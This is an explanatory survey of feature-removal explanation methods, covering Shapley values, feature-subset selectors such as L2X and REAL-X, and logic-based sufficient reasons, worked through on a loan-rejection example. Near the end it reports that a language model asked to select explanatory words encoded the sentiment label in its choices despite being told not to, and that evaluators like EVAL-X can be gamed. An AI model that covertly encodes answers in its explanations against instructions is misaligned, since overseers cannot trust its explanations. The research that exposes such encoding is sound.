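# How counterfactual and feature-subset explanations compare with attribution scores

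## Removing features from a model and scoring them

A machine-learning model is a function, fitted to past data, that makes a prediction from the description of a case. Lenders use such models to estimate whether an applicant will repay, and hospitals use them to estimate a patient's risk of disease. The items in the description, such as income or age, are the model's features. Many current models combine their features through so many operations that nobody can find the reason for a prediction by inspecting the model's parameters. Researchers in explainable AI have therefore developed methods that run the model on altered versions of an input and record how the output changes. Part of the demand for these methods comes from law. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) cites the European Union's data protection rules and the notices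 that American lenders must send to applicants they turn down.

An explanation of a single prediction usually takes one of three forms. Attribution scores give each feature a number for its influence on the prediction. A feature-subset explanation returns a small set of features without scores. A counterfactual explanation is an altered input, close to the original, that receives a different prediction. For example, a bank might tell an applicant that it would have approved the loan if there had been a guarantor. All three require the model's output for inputs in which some features' original values have been replaced, so a method must specify what replaces them.

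### Outputs and decisions

Let N = {1, …, n} be the set of features and x the input whose prediction needs explaining. The model outputs a number f(x), such as an estimated probability of default. The decision F(x) is a yes or a no, usually made by comparing f(x) with a threshold. A change to the input can therefore change f a lot without changing F. For example, if a lender rejects everyone whose estimated risk exceeds 0.5, an applicant whose estimate falls from 0.9 to 0.6 is still rejected.

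### Why a feature cannot simply be left out

A trained model needs a value for every feature. A linear credit model that multiplies income by a weight has to receive some number for income. If the software replaces a missing income with zero, the model treats the applicant as someone with no income rather than someone whose income is unknown. A decision tree that splits on income cannot choose a branch without it. Lundberg and Lee (2017), whose paper *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* introduced the widely used SHAP scores, note that most models cannot handle arbitrary patterns of missing values, so they replace the missing values with an average over possible ones.

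An explanation that removes features needs a function that the model alone does not supply. This function takes any set S of kept features and their values, and returns an output. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) set two conditions for it. The output must not depend on the original values of the removed features, and it must equal the model's output f(x) when S contains every feature. Many functions meet both conditions for the same model, so there are many removal rules.

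Some popular procedures fail the first condition. LIME, a method that fits a simple linear model around one prediction, removes a categorical feature in a table by replacing its value with one drawn from all the other values, so the result still depends on the original value. Blurring part of a photograph also leaves information behind, since large shapes such as mountains remain visible. Covert and colleagues conclude that neither procedure fully removes a feature.

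Language models are a partial exception to the need for replacement values. *TabSHAP* (Chaudhary, Agarwal and Alladi, 2026) fine-tunes a language model to classify people from records written as text, such as "age:50 workclass:private". To remove a feature, it deletes the whole field without substituting a mean or placeholder, and leaves the surrounding instructions unchanged. The shorter record is still a new input, and the model's output depends on how it has learned to treat incomplete records.

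### The main removal rules

The symbol x_S denotes the values of x on the features in S, and z is a source of replacement values. Then f(x_S, z_N∖S) is the model's output on a hybrid input that takes the features in S from x and all others from z. The value function v(S) describes how the model behaves when only the features in S are known. For methods that explain the output f, the common rules for defining v are as follows.

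| Removal rule | v(S) | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Default value | f(x_S, z_N∖S) for one fixed z | a choice of z |
| Marginal | average of f(x_S, z_N∖S) over all z in the data | a sample of the data |
| Conditional | the same average, over only those z that agree with x on S | an estimate of how the features depend on one another |
| Surrogate model | g(x_S), where g imitates f on incomplete inputs | one additional trained model |
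| Retrained models | f_S(x_S), where f_S learned from the features in S alone | up to 2ⁿ trained models |

Lin, Covert and Lee (2023) point out in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* that the default, marginal and conditional rules are one formula with three different distributions of replacement values. Their results can differ widely, as an invented example shows. Suppose half of a lender's past applicants had a low income and little savings, the other half had a high income and ample savings, and the model rejects exactly those with little savings. Now we remove the savings of an applicant from the poorer half and keep the income. If the default value is ample savings, the model approves, so v = 0. Under the marginal rule, half of the replacement values lead to a rejection, so v = 1/2. Under the conditional rule, v = 1, because every past applicant with a low income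 also had little savings.

Default values are the easiest rule to apply, since each v(S) takes a single run of the model, but they are difficult to choose. Zero is a natural default for some features but meaningless for others, and the mean of a yes-or-no feature is a value that no real case has. Chen and colleagues note that in images, a pixel that already matches the default cannot receive any credit, no matter what it contributes to the picture.

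The marginal rule averages over many default values, so it doesn't depend on any single one. But it combines values without regard to whether they belong together, so the model may have to score applicants who could not exist. Chen and colleagues describe the rule as changing the numbers that enter the computer rather than the facts those numbers represent. That is an advantage for someone who wants to know which inputs the model's formula uses.

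The conditional rule keeps the combinations realistic, but it is hard to estimate. If the kept features include a height of 5.879 feet, the average may cover only one person, because nobody else in the data has exactly that height. Analysts can accept near matches or assume that the data follow a known distribution. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) offers two more flexible techniques. One trains a model to fill in the missing features with plausible values. The other trains a surrogate, a second model that learns to reproduce f's outputs from inputs with features hidden at random. If training minimises squared error, the ideal surrogate returns exactly the conditional average, so the surrogate is best seen as a way to compute the conditional rule.

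Retraining builds a separate model for each set of kept features, and 20 features give more than a million such sets. Besides the computation this takes, if each new model learns from the original labels (who in fact repaid), v describes a family of models that may have little to do with the one that made the prediction. Olsen and Christensen (2026), in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, avoid this problem by fitting each separate model to the outputs of f. They also reduce the computation by using TabPFN, a network pre-trained on more than 100 million synthetic tables, which takes a new table as context and makes predictions without further training. In most of their tests, TabPFN gave the most accurate conditional values. *Interpretable Machine Learning for TabPFN* (2024) uses the same ability to explain TabPFN itself. On three tasks with six features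 each, supplying the table without the removed columns nearly always gave a smaller error than approximating the retraining with the same amount of computation.

Researchers disagree about which rule is right. Covert and colleagues give the main theoretical argument for the conditional rule. They treat the model's output as an estimate of a probability and require its outputs on partial inputs to obey the laws of probability too. They prove that, for any given data distribution, only conditional averaging over that distribution meets this requirement. Using default values meets it only for a fictitious distribution in which every case has those values. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites the objection of Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum that conditioning confuses association with causation. It treats the two rules, which give the same result when the features are independent, as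 answers to different questions. Sources also disagree about which rule is more widely used. Olsen and Christensen call the conditional version standard, while *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (February 2026) finds that the marginal version has become dominant and that the most common software uses it.

### Three choices that define a method

A rule for removing features is only one part of an explanation method. Covert and colleagues show that 26 existing methods each result from three separate choices: how to remove features, which model behaviour to examine, and how to summarise the results.

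The behaviour is usually the model's output for one input. It can also be the error of that output against the true label, or the average error over a whole dataset, in which case the explanation is about the model in general rather than one applicant. Each choice gives a value function v, which assigns a number to every set of features.

A summary is necessary because v has too many values to show. Four features give 16 values, and 30 give more than a billion. The framework summarizes v either as a score for each feature or as a single set of influential features, such as a small set that keeps the output high when all the others are removed. None of the 26 methods returns an altered input as its explanation, so the framework does not directly cover counterfactual explanations.

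The three choices are independent. Occlusion, an early method for images, sets patches of pixels to zero, examines the model's output, and scores each patch by how much the output drops. Replacing the zeros with a conditional average gives another published method, Prediction Difference Analysis. Covert and colleagues recombined the choices to build and compare more than 60 new methods. Two methods may therefore disagree about the same prediction because they remove features differently, even if they summarize the results in the same way.

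### A loan application

A small example makes it possible to compute every score by hand. An applicant for a loan shows four warning signs:

1. low income
2. a past default
3. little savings
4. no guarantor

Lender A rejects any application that shows sign 1 and also either sign 2 or both signs 3 and 4. The applicant shows all four signs, so lender A rejects the application.

Removing a sign here means setting it to absent. This is the default-value rule, with an applicant who has no warning signs as the source z of replacement values. The behaviour to explain is the decision F, so v(S) = 1 if lender A still rejects the applicant when only the signs in S remain, and v(S) = 0 if it approves. Of the 16 possible sets, five have v(S) = 1:

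- {1, 2}
- {1, 2, 3}
- {1, 2, 4}
- {1, 3, 4}
- {1, 2, 3, 4}

Every other set either lacks sign 1 or lacks enough of the remaining signs to support a rejection.

### Leave-one-out scores

The simplest score compares the full input with the input that lacks one feature:

score of i = v(N) − v(N∖{i})

For lender A, v(N) = 1. Removing sign 1 leaves {2, 3, 4}, which is not on the list, so v falls to 0 and sign 1 scores 1 − 0 = 1. Removing sign 2, 3 or 4 leaves {1, 3, 4}, {1, 2, 4} or {1, 2, 3}, respectively. All three sets still lead to rejection, so each of these signs scores 1 − 1 = 0. The leave-one-out scores are (1, 0, 0, 0).

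Computing these scores takes only n + 1 values of v, and each score shows whether the decision would change if that one sign, and no other, were absent. The scores are a poor guide to features that can substitute for each other. The past default scores zero, although it is enough, together with low income, for a rejection, because the missing savings and guarantor would have led to the same decision. Adding each sign alone to an applicant with none does not help here, since no single sign leads to a rejection and all four scores would be zero.

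### The Shapley value

The Shapley value takes every combination of features into account. Lloyd Shapley devised it in the early 1950s for cooperative games, in which players earn a joint payoff and need a fair way to divide it. In an explanation, the features are the players and v gives the payoff of each group. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) describes a procedure in which features are added one at a time in a random order, and each is credited with the change in v when it enters. A feature's Shapley value is its average credit over all orders.

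In the order 3, 1, 4, 2, for example, the applicant first has little savings (v = 0), then also a low income (v = 0), then also no guarantor. The set is now {1, 3, 4}, so lender A rejects the applicant and sign 4 receives the whole credit of 1. Adding sign 2 last doesn't change the decision.

Many orders place the same features ahead of i, and grouping them gives the usual formula:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

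The sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the features of S come before i. With four features, this share is 3/12 when S has zero or three features, and 1/12 when S has one or two. For lender A, the second bracket is 1 if adding sign i turns an approval into a rejection, and 0 otherwise.

| Sign | Sets S that the sign turns into a rejection | Sum of weights | Shapley value |
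|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {2}, {2, 3}, {2, 4}, {3, 4}, {2, 3, 4} | 1/12 + 1/12 + 1/12 + 1/12 + 3/12 | 7/12 |
| 2 | {1}, {1, 3}, {1, 4} | 1/12 + 1/12 + 1/12 | 3/12 |
| 3 | {1, 4} | 1/12 | 1/12 |
| 4 | {1, 3} | 1/12 | 1/12 |

Sign 1 tips the decision in 14 of the 24 orders, sign 2 in 6, and signs 3 and 4 in 2 each. Unlike the leave-one-out scores, the Shapley values give some credit to every sign that can contribute to a rejection.

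Four properties define the Shapley value, and no other way of scoring has all of them:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to v(N) − v(∅), where ∅ is the empty set. For lender A they add up to 1.
- Symmetry: two features that make the same difference to every set receive the same score, as signs 3 and 4 do.
- Dummy: a feature that never changes v scores zero. If the application form also recorded the applicant's favourite colour, lender A's rule would give it a score of 0.
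- Linearity: if v is a weighted sum of several value functions, its scores are the same weighted sum of their scores.

Efficiency distinguishes the Shapley value from the closely related Banzhaf value, which gives every set S the same weight. For lender A, the Banzhaf values are 5/8, 3/8, 1/8 and 1/8. They rank the features in the same order as the Shapley values, but they add up to 10/8, so one cannot read them as shares of a single decision.

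Exact computation requires all 2ⁿ values of v because it considers every combination of features. In practice, software samples some of the orders or sets. Lundberg and Lee also showed that a linear regression fitted to v, with suitable weights on the sets, has the Shapley values as its coefficients. Their KernelSHAP method estimates these values by fitting the regression to a sample of sets.

The uniqueness proof often cited as a reason to trust the Shapley value takes v as given, so it doesn't establish which removal rule should produce v. Sundararajan and Najmi argue that the uniqueness result is meaningless for explanation because many value functions are in use, each with its own "unique" scores. For the lender whose model looks only at savings, the marginal rule gives income a score of 0 and savings 1/2. The conditional rule gives each 1/4, because a low income reveals that the applicant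 has little savings, and so income receives credit in a model that does not use it. The dummy property holds under both rules, but it applies to v rather than f, and income does change v under the conditional rule. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight versions of the Shapley value on credit, fraud and other data, including one that takes its replacement values from counterfactuals, and none scored best on every measure.

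## Small feature sets found by optimisation

Shapley values describe every feature, including those that contribute almost nothing to the prediction. One family of methods instead returns only a small set of features. These methods use optimisation with the same value function v to find a small set that has a high value by itself, or one whose removal leaves a low value.

### Five optimisation problems

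Covert and colleagues reduce eight selection methods to five problems, in which |S| stands for the number of features in S:

- Keep, with a threshold: minimise |S| subject to v(S) ≥ t
- Keep, with a fixed size: maximise v(S) subject to |S| = k
- Keep, with a penalty: maximise v(S) − λ|S|
- Remove: minimise v(N∖S) + λ|S|
- Split: maximise v(S) − γv(N∖S) − λ|S|

The user sets the positive numbers t, k, λ and γ. The penalty λ applies to each feature in S, so adding a feature improves the objective only if it improves the value by more than λ. The "keep" problem is to find a few features that give a high value when the model is given no others, and the "remove" problem is to find a few features without which the value is low. The "split" problem combines these two aims, and γ sets the weight of the second.

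| Method | Problem | What stands in for removed features | How it searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal Image Representation | keep, threshold | values extended from neighbouring pixels | deletes image segments step by step |
| L2X | keep, fixed size | zeros, which a second network learns to read | trained selector |
| Extremal Perturbations | keep, fixed size | blur | continuous mask |
| INVASE | keep, penalty | zeros, with a model trained on incomplete inputs | trained selector |
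| REAL-X | keep, penalty | a "missing" marker, which a surrogate learns to read | trained selector |
| FIDO-CA | keep, penalty | pixels from a generative model | continuous mask |
| Meaningful Perturbations | remove | blur | continuous mask |
| Masking Model | split | default values | trained network that outputs a mask |

The methods also differ in what v measures. The image methods that optimise a mask use the model's output for one class, so a high v(S) means a high score for that class. L2X and REAL-X use how close the output on S is to the output on the full input, so a high v(S) means that S reproduces the original prediction. INVASE uses the expected error against the true label.

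### Two answers for the same applicant

For Lender A's rule, we can solve these problems by checking all 16 sets. In the "keep" problem with a penalty, the set {1, 2}, low income and a past default, leads to a rejection and has an objective value of 1 − 2λ. Larger sets that lead to a rejection have values of at most 1 − 3λ, and the empty set has a value of 0. The solution is therefore {1, 2} if λ is below 1/2 and the empty set if it is above 1/2. The threshold version with t = 1 and the fixed-size version with k = 2 also return {1, 2}.

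In the "remove" problem, leaving the application unchanged gives an objective value of 1, because lender A rejects it. Removing sign 1 alone leads to an approval, so the value is λ. Removing signs 2 and 3 together, or 2 and 4, also leads to an approval but gives a value of 2λ. For any λ below 1, the answer is {1}.

Both answers are right. The first tells the applicant that a low income and a past default would have been enough for a rejection, even with good savings and a guarantor. Low income would not have been enough by itself, so {1} cannot be the answer to the "keep" problem. The second tells the applicant that lender A would have approved the loan if the income had been higher, whatever the other three signs. The past default adds nothing to that statement, so it does not belong in the answer to the "remove" problem. (Since the applicant without sign 1 is an altered input with a different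 decision, the "remove" problem comes close to a search for a counterfactual.)

Either set can be the solution to the "split" problem. With γ = 2, the solution is {1, 2} for λ below 1, {1} for λ between 1 and 2, and the empty set for λ above 2.

A similar difference appears in language models. *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought* (2026) scores each token, a word or piece of a word, in the reasoning a model writes before it answers. One score measures how much the computation depends on the token when the full reasoning is present, and the other measures how much the token's internal representation helps when the model has no other reasoning to work from. In a school arithmetic problem with the solution $4 × 30 = $120, the first score was highest for the numbers, while the second ranked words about buying, spending and currency highly. The two overlapped on some tokens that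 carried the answer, and the method combines them to decide which tokens to keep when it shortens the reasoning. This is a single example, but it shows that the two questions can have different answers in a system far more complicated than lender A's rule.

### From a discrete search to a mask

Solving most of these problems exactly requires all 2ⁿ values of v, as computing exact Shapley values does, unless we make assumptions about the model. Fixing the subset size reduces this number, but 30 features still have 142,506 subsets of exactly five. An image has thousands of pixels, so practical methods approximate the search.

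Minimal Image Representation uses a greedy search. It divides the image into segments and repeatedly deletes the segment whose removal lowers the class probability least, until the model misclassifies the image. A greedy search can miss the smallest set. If it started with lender A's full application and happened to remove the past default first, it would reach {1, 3, 4}. Removing any of these three signs would turn the rejection into an approval, so the search would stop there, although another pair of signs is enough for a rejection.

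*Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi, 2019) introduced Extremal Perturbations, a method that searches with a continuous mask. The mask assigns each pixel a number between 0 and 1. A pixel at 1 stays sharp, a pixel at 0 is fully blurred, and a pixel in between is partially blurred. Because a slight change in the mask changes the model's output only slightly, the software can compute the direction in which the output rises fastest and adjust all the mask values at once, in 1,600 small steps.

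This freedom creates two difficulties. The first is that the mask can take values between 0 and 1, although the result should be a set. Fong and colleagues fix the fraction a of the image that the mask may keep. At each step they sort the mask's values and compare them with a list in which a fraction a of the entries are ones and the rest zeros. A heavy penalty on the difference pushes the mask towards the required area and its values towards 0 or 1. The second difficulty is that an unrestricted search tends to find scattered patterns that exploit quirks of the network. The method therefore builds the mask from smooth patches, whose values cannot change from pixel to pixel faster than a chosen limit.

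The software repeats the search for areas of 5, 10, 20, 40, 60 and 80 per cent and reports the smallest area at which the output reaches a threshold, by default the score of the untouched image. Each search has a fixed size, but the final answer addresses the threshold problem. Keeping more of an input does not always raise v, since the rest of a picture can count against the class. In a picture of a porcupine, about 15 per cent of the image scored higher than the whole.

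Fong and colleagues conclude that no smaller mask produces an equally strong response. Their conclusion holds if each search finds the best mask for its area, which searching in small steps cannot guarantee. Methods that prove such statements about a feature set use logic instead of this kind of search.

The same search can apply to a model's internal parts. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) looks for the smallest set of components in a language model that reproduces a prediction when all other components at that position are set to zero. In models with 124 million to seven billion parameters, sets of two to 21 components, out of tens of thousands, were enough. Random sets of the same size never reproduced a prediction. The search reports no set if it runs out of repair rounds, so these sizes describe only the predictions for which it succeeded.

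### From a discrete search to a trained network

Optimising a mask takes many runs of the model for every image. A learned selector moves this work into training. L2X, short for "learning to explain", trains two networks together, a selector and a predictor. The selector takes the whole input and gives each feature a weight, and the method uses these weights to sample k features. The predictor receives those k features, with zeros in place of the rest. Training adjusts both networks so that the predictor's output matches the model's as closely as possible.

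*Learning to Explain* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) derives this procedure from mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Ideally, the selector would choose the k features that carry the most information about the model's output. Computing this information exactly would require the distribution of the output for every possible feature set. Training instead raises a lower bound on it, which is the predictor's average log-probability for the output, up to a constant.

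Each feature is either drawn or not, so the effect of a small change in the weights cannot be calculated directly during training. L2X therefore approximates the draw with the Gumbel-softmax trick, which adds random noise to the logarithms of the weights, divides by a small number called the temperature, and converts the results into positive numbers that sum to 1. At a low temperature, one of these numbers is close to 1 and the rest are close to 0. L2X makes k such draws and keeps each feature's largest number across them. The result is close to a list of zeros and at most k ones, and it changes smoothly with the weights. Multiplying each feature by its number in this list hides the features whose numbers are near zero.

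After training, L2X's selector explains a new input in a single run by returning the k features with the largest weights, whereas LIME and KernelSHAP need thousands of runs of the original model for each input. *Explainability as statistical inference* (2022) separates L2X into a selector, a predictor and a rule for filling in the unselected features. L2X sets these features to zero, which is one of several possible removal rules.

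A trained model can also predict the effect of removing features without removing them. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) trains an explainer model to predict whether a language model's answer would change if a given set of tokens, such as a hint in the prompt, were missing, and what the new answer would be. The explainer does not choose the set, so finding a small one would still require a search.

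### Selection as a comparison of payoffs

Feature selection seems to have little to do with dividing a payoff among players, but Covert and colleagues connect the two through a quantity called excess. Suppose each player i in a cooperative game is offered a payment aᵢ. The excess of a coalition S is the difference between what its members could earn by themselves and what they would receive together:

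e(S, a) = v(S) − Σ aᵢ, summed over all i in S

A coalition with a high excess has reason to reject the offer, since its members could do better without the others. If every player receives the same payment λ, the excess is e(S, a) = v(S) − λ|S|, which is the quantity the "keep" problem with a penalty maximises. INVASE, REAL-X and FIDO-CA therefore choose the coalition with the highest excess under equal payments. The threshold and fixed-size versions use payments of zero, so the excess is v(S).

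The "remove" problem instead minimises the excess of the features that remain after S is removed. Since |S| = n − |N∖S|, its cost v(N∖S) + λ|S| equals that excess plus the constant λn. Meaningful Perturbations thus looks for the coalition with the lowest excess under equal payments and returns the other features. With λ = 1/4, lender A's coalition {1, 2} has the highest excess, 1/2, and {2, 3, 4} has the lowest, −3/4, so the method returns {1}. The "split" problem maximises a weighted difference between the excess of S and that of the remaining features, with a payment of λ/(1 + γ) per feature.

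This result requires equal payments. If the four signs received their Shapley values of 7/12, 3/12, 1/12 and 1/12, the coalition with the highest excess would be {1, 3, 4}, at 1/4, compared with 1/6 for {1, 2}. The selection methods do not first compute fair scores and then pick the features with the best ones. The analogy is also limited because, as Covert and colleagues point out, features cannot refuse to take part in a model.

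The excess result shows that the methods are closely related. Setting γ to 0 turns the "split" problem into the "keep" problem with a penalty. Making γ and λ very large while keeping their ratio fixed turns it into the "remove" problem. However, a penalty cannot always replace a fixed set size. For lender A, no λ makes a set of exactly one or three signs the only best answer, but setting k to 1 or 3 always gives a set of that size.

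### Why the Shapley properties do not select a method

Covert and colleagues checked which of the properties that single out the Shapley value have a counterpart for sets and found three:

- Symmetry: if two features make the same difference to every set and the best set contains only one of them, swapping them gives another best set.
- Dummy: if a feature never changes v, there is a best set without it.
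- Marginalism: if every feature adds the same amounts under two value functions, the same sets are best for both.

Two of these need a qualification. If the user fixes the size of the set, it may have to include useless features. For example, if a lender looks only at savings, k = 2 forces a second feature into the explanation. If the user fixes a threshold instead, marginalism can fail, because adding a constant to v changes which sets exceed the threshold without changing any feature's marginal contribution.

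Efficiency and additivity (the part of linearity that concerns sums of value functions) have no apparent counterpart for feature sets. A set has no numbers that could add up to v(N) − v(∅), and there is no obvious way to add one best set to another. Efficiency distinguishes the Shapley value from its close relatives, and without it the three remaining properties are too weak to decide between methods. The "keep" problem with a penalty and the "remove" problem satisfy all three for every λ, yet they return {1, 2} and {1} for the same applicant. A user therefore has to choose between them according to the question being asked.

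### The size setting and correlated features

Covert and colleagues object that the selected set depends on numbers the user has to supply. The set can change abruptly with λ. In Lender A's case, the "keep" problem returns two signs at λ = 0.49 and none at λ = 0.51. Fong and colleagues add that λ is hard to interpret because it trades a model's output against an area, and the two have no common unit. A fixed k is easier to understand, and Chen, Song and colleagues prefer to let the user choose it. But *Bounded logit attention* (2021) notes that L2X then returns explanations of the same size for every input, whether one feature is enough to determine the output or ten are needed.

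One response is to replace λ with a quantity that is easier to interpret. Extremal Perturbations tries several areas and keeps the smallest one that preserves the score. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, choose the setting that selects the fewest features while keeping accuracy within 5 per cent of that of a model that uses all the features. The user still has to pick a tolerance, but can say what it means. People who read only the top few Shapley values also have to choose a cutoff, but they can see the scores of the features they leave out.

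When two correlated features carry the same information, a small set needs only one of them, and the reader may conclude that the other is irrelevant. For the earlier lender whose model uses only savings, keeping either income or savings gives v = 1 under the conditional rule. The "keep" problem then has two equally good answers, even though the model never uses income. Under the marginal rule, savings is the single best answer.

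Also solving the "remove" problem can recover the hidden feature. Under the conditional rule, removing savings alone changes nothing, because savings can be inferred from income. The value falls to 1/2 only when both are removed, so for λ below 1/4 the solution to the "remove" problem contains both features. Another remedy, suggested by the symmetry property, is to list every best set instead of one. For lender A, this would still miss {1, 3, 4}, which also leads to a rejection but is larger than {1, 2}.

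### Selectors that encode the prediction

The most serious objection concerns learned selectors. Jethani and colleagues found that a selector trained together with its predictor can learn to encode the class in its choice of features. It can do this because it reads the whole input and can work out the class itself. For example, a selector for loan applications could keep the income field in every application that the model rejects and the savings field in every other. The predictor could then predict the model's decision from which field is present, without using its value.

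Jethani and colleagues prove that the training objective rewards this behaviour. If the features determine the class and there are at least as many features as classes, the best solution with a size penalty selects at most one feature per input. They demonstrate the effect with L2X on images of handwritten digits. Although no single pixel holds enough information to identify a digit so reliably, the predictor named the right digit in 96.0 per cent of cases from one pixel out of 784, compared with 97.8 per cent for a model that saw the whole image.

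To expose such codes, they built an evaluator called EVAL-X. It is trained to predict the class from randomly chosen sets of features, so it cannot learn a particular selector's code. When EVAL-X was given the pixels L2X had selected, its accuracy fell to 11.4 per cent, about the level of guessing among ten digits. Accepting the smallest set that preserves accuracy does not prevent such codes, since L2X preserved accuracy with one pixel.

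Joint training can also hide a feature that determines which others matter. In patients with chest pain, doctors may examine heart images if the level of troponin, a marker of heart injury, is abnormal, and a chest X-ray if it is normal. A selector can keep the heart images and omit the troponin level, even though the prediction depends on it, because the selection of those images already indicates to the predictor that the level was abnormal.

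Jethani and colleagues propose REAL-X as a remedy. Like EVAL-X, its predictor learns from random feature sets and never adapts to the selector's choices. In three artificial datasets where one feature determined which formula applied, REAL-X selected that feature every time, while L2X did so in 24 to 62 per cent of cases and INVASE in 38 to 47 per cent. However, REAL-X selected somewhat more irrelevant features than INVASE. On the digits, REAL-X's accuracy under EVAL-X was 86.7 per cent. Two radiologists ranked four methods' selections on 50 chest X-rays by whether they showed enough to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and L2X came last with 3.57.

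An explanation can mislead even without a jointly trained predictor, if the method picks features that favour one class. *Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) gives the example of a hospital note saying that a patient "denies chest pain". Dropping "denies" could raise the apparent risk of readmission from 55 to 80 per cent. Attribution methods such as SHAP and LIME have the same weakness when a user keeps only the highest-scoring features for one class. The remedy is to define v as closeness to the model's full set of class probabilities, as REAL-X does, so that a set loses value when it makes the prediction look too certain. The two definitions of v would disagree about the porcupine whose mask scored higher than the whole picture.

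EVAL-X is itself easy to game. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) constructed explanations of film reviews from the predicted labels, without otherwise consulting the model. With ten tokens per review, one of these schemes reached 83.7 per cent accuracy under EVAL-X, high enough to escape detection. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations That Reveal All Through the Definition of Encoding*, explain such failures by defining encoding. An explanation encodes if the choice of features still carries information about the label once their values are known. They prove that EVAL-X and two other common tests do not reliably rank explanations without encoding above those with it, and they offer a new test, STRIPE-X, that does. Using STRIPE-X, they found that a language model selecting words to explain the sentiment of film reviews encoded the label in its explanations,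 even though the prompt had told it to avoid this.

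## Feature sets that guarantee the prediction

A mask that keeps a porcupine recognisable when the rest of the image is blurred has been tested with only one kind of replacement, so we don't know what the network would do if other pixels filled the blurred area. Formal explainability uses logic and automated reasoning to find features that fix a machine-learning model's decision whatever values the other features take. In *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, Marques-Silva (2022) traces the field to two research teams that began independently. He criticises informal methods because they can produce an explanation that fits both a declined and an approved loan application.

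### The worst case over replacement values

A set S is a sufficient reason for the decision F(x) if

F(x_S, z_N∖S) = F(x) for every z

Here z ranges over all possible inputs, not only those in the data. For lender A, low income and a past default, {1, 2}, are a sufficient reason, because they lead to a rejection regardless of the applicant's savings or whether they have a guarantor. Low income and little savings, {1, 3}, are not a sufficient reason, because an applicant with both would still get the loan if they had a guarantor and no past default.

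The condition "for every z" defines a rule for removing features. Suppose f is an estimated risk and the lender rejects everyone above 0.5. Let v(S) be the lowest risk possible when the features in S stay fixed and the others can take any values. Then S guarantees the rejection exactly when v(S) exceeds 0.5. This v meets both of Covert and colleagues' conditions for removing features. It takes the minimum over replacement values, whereas the marginal and conditional rules take an average.

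Every sign counts towards rejection at lender A, so the worst case for a rejection is an applicant who has none of the removed signs. The default used so far is this case, so the five sets with v(S) = 1 are exactly lender A's sufficient reasons. If a feature's effect depends on the other features, there may be no single default that is the worst case for every set.

These sets have several names. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2022), in *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees*, treat "prime implicant explanation" and "abductive explanation" as synonyms of "sufficient reason". In logic, an implicant of a formula is a combination of conditions that makes the formula true, and it is prime if no condition can be left out. Authors differ on whether the name implies that the set is minimal in this way. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *From Robustness to Explainability and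 Back Again*, call any set that gives the guarantee a "weak" abductive explanation, and drop the word "weak" only if every feature in the set is needed.

The set of all features is always a sufficient reason, so some form of minimality is needed. A sufficient reason is subset-minimal if dropping any of its features removes the guarantee, and it is a smallest one if no other sufficient reason has fewer features. Lender A has two subset-minimal sufficient reasons, {1, 2} and {1, 3, 4}, but only {1, 2} is smallest. A single decision can also have many smallest sufficient reasons. If a lender approves everyone who meets at least six of eleven conditions, and an applicant meets all eleven, then any six of them form a subset-minimal sufficient reason, which gives 462 different explanations of the same size for one approval.

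### Dropping features one at a time

A simple procedure, the deletion algorithm, finds a subset-minimal sufficient reason:

1. Start with S = N.
2. Take the features in any order. For each feature i, check whether S∖{i} still guarantees the decision.
3. If it does, remove i from S. Otherwise keep it.

The algorithm checks each feature only once. This is enough because fixing more features leaves fewer replacement values to consider, so any set that contains a sufficient reason is also a sufficient reason. If a feature could be dropped from the final set, the algorithm would have removed it when checking it. At that point S contained everything in the final set and perhaps more, so the guarantee would have held without that feature.

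The result depends on the order in which the algorithm tries to remove features. For lender A, it returns {1, 3, 4}, as in the greedy search described earlier, if it tries the past default before both the savings and the guarantor. This happens in 8 of the 24 possible orders, such as 1, 2, 3, 4. In the other 16, such as 4, 3, 2, 1, it returns {1, 2}. The order is thus a hidden setting, like the penalty λ in the optimisation methods, that can decide which reason the applicant hears.

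The computing time depends on how hard each check is. In a decision tree, software can follow every branch that the fixed values allow and check whether they all end in the same decision. Arenas and colleagues note that this takes time proportional to the size of the tree. Finding a smallest sufficient reason is much harder. Barceló and colleagues proved in 2020 that this is NP-hard even for decision trees, so no algorithm can do it in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the input size unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

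For a neural network, even a single check is difficult, because it has to cover every combination of replacement values. Huang and Marques-Silva use Marabou for this, a program that tests whether small changes to an input can alter a network's decision. They also weaken the guarantee to cover only inputs within a chosen distance of x. One of their examples is a rule that returns 1 if 0 < x₁ < 2 and 4x₁ ≥ x₂ + x₃. At the input (1, 1, 1), the only sufficient reason contains all three features. If the changes can total at most 1, fixing x₁ alone guarantees the prediction.

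### Guarantees that hold with a given probability

One combination of values, however unusual, can prevent a set from being a sufficient reason. Several researchers have therefore replaced "for every z" with a probability. S is a δ-sufficient reason if

Pr(F(z) = F(x) given z_S = x_S) ≥ δ

where z is a random input and the user chooses δ between 0 and 1. This is the conditional removal rule, applied to the question of whether the decision stays the same.

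The relaxed condition can give smaller sets. Suppose lender A's four signs are independent and each is present with probability 1/2. Lender A then rejects 5/8 of applicants with a low income, so {1} is a δ-sufficient reason for any δ up to 5/8. A strict guarantee needs at least two signs.

The probability depends on the distribution of z, so setting δ = 1 gives the strict definition only if every combination of values can occur. The earlier lender's model uses only savings, yet low income gives a rejection with probability 1 under the distribution of past applicants. Low income is still not a sufficient reason in the strict sense, because the model would approve an applicant with a low income and ample savings.

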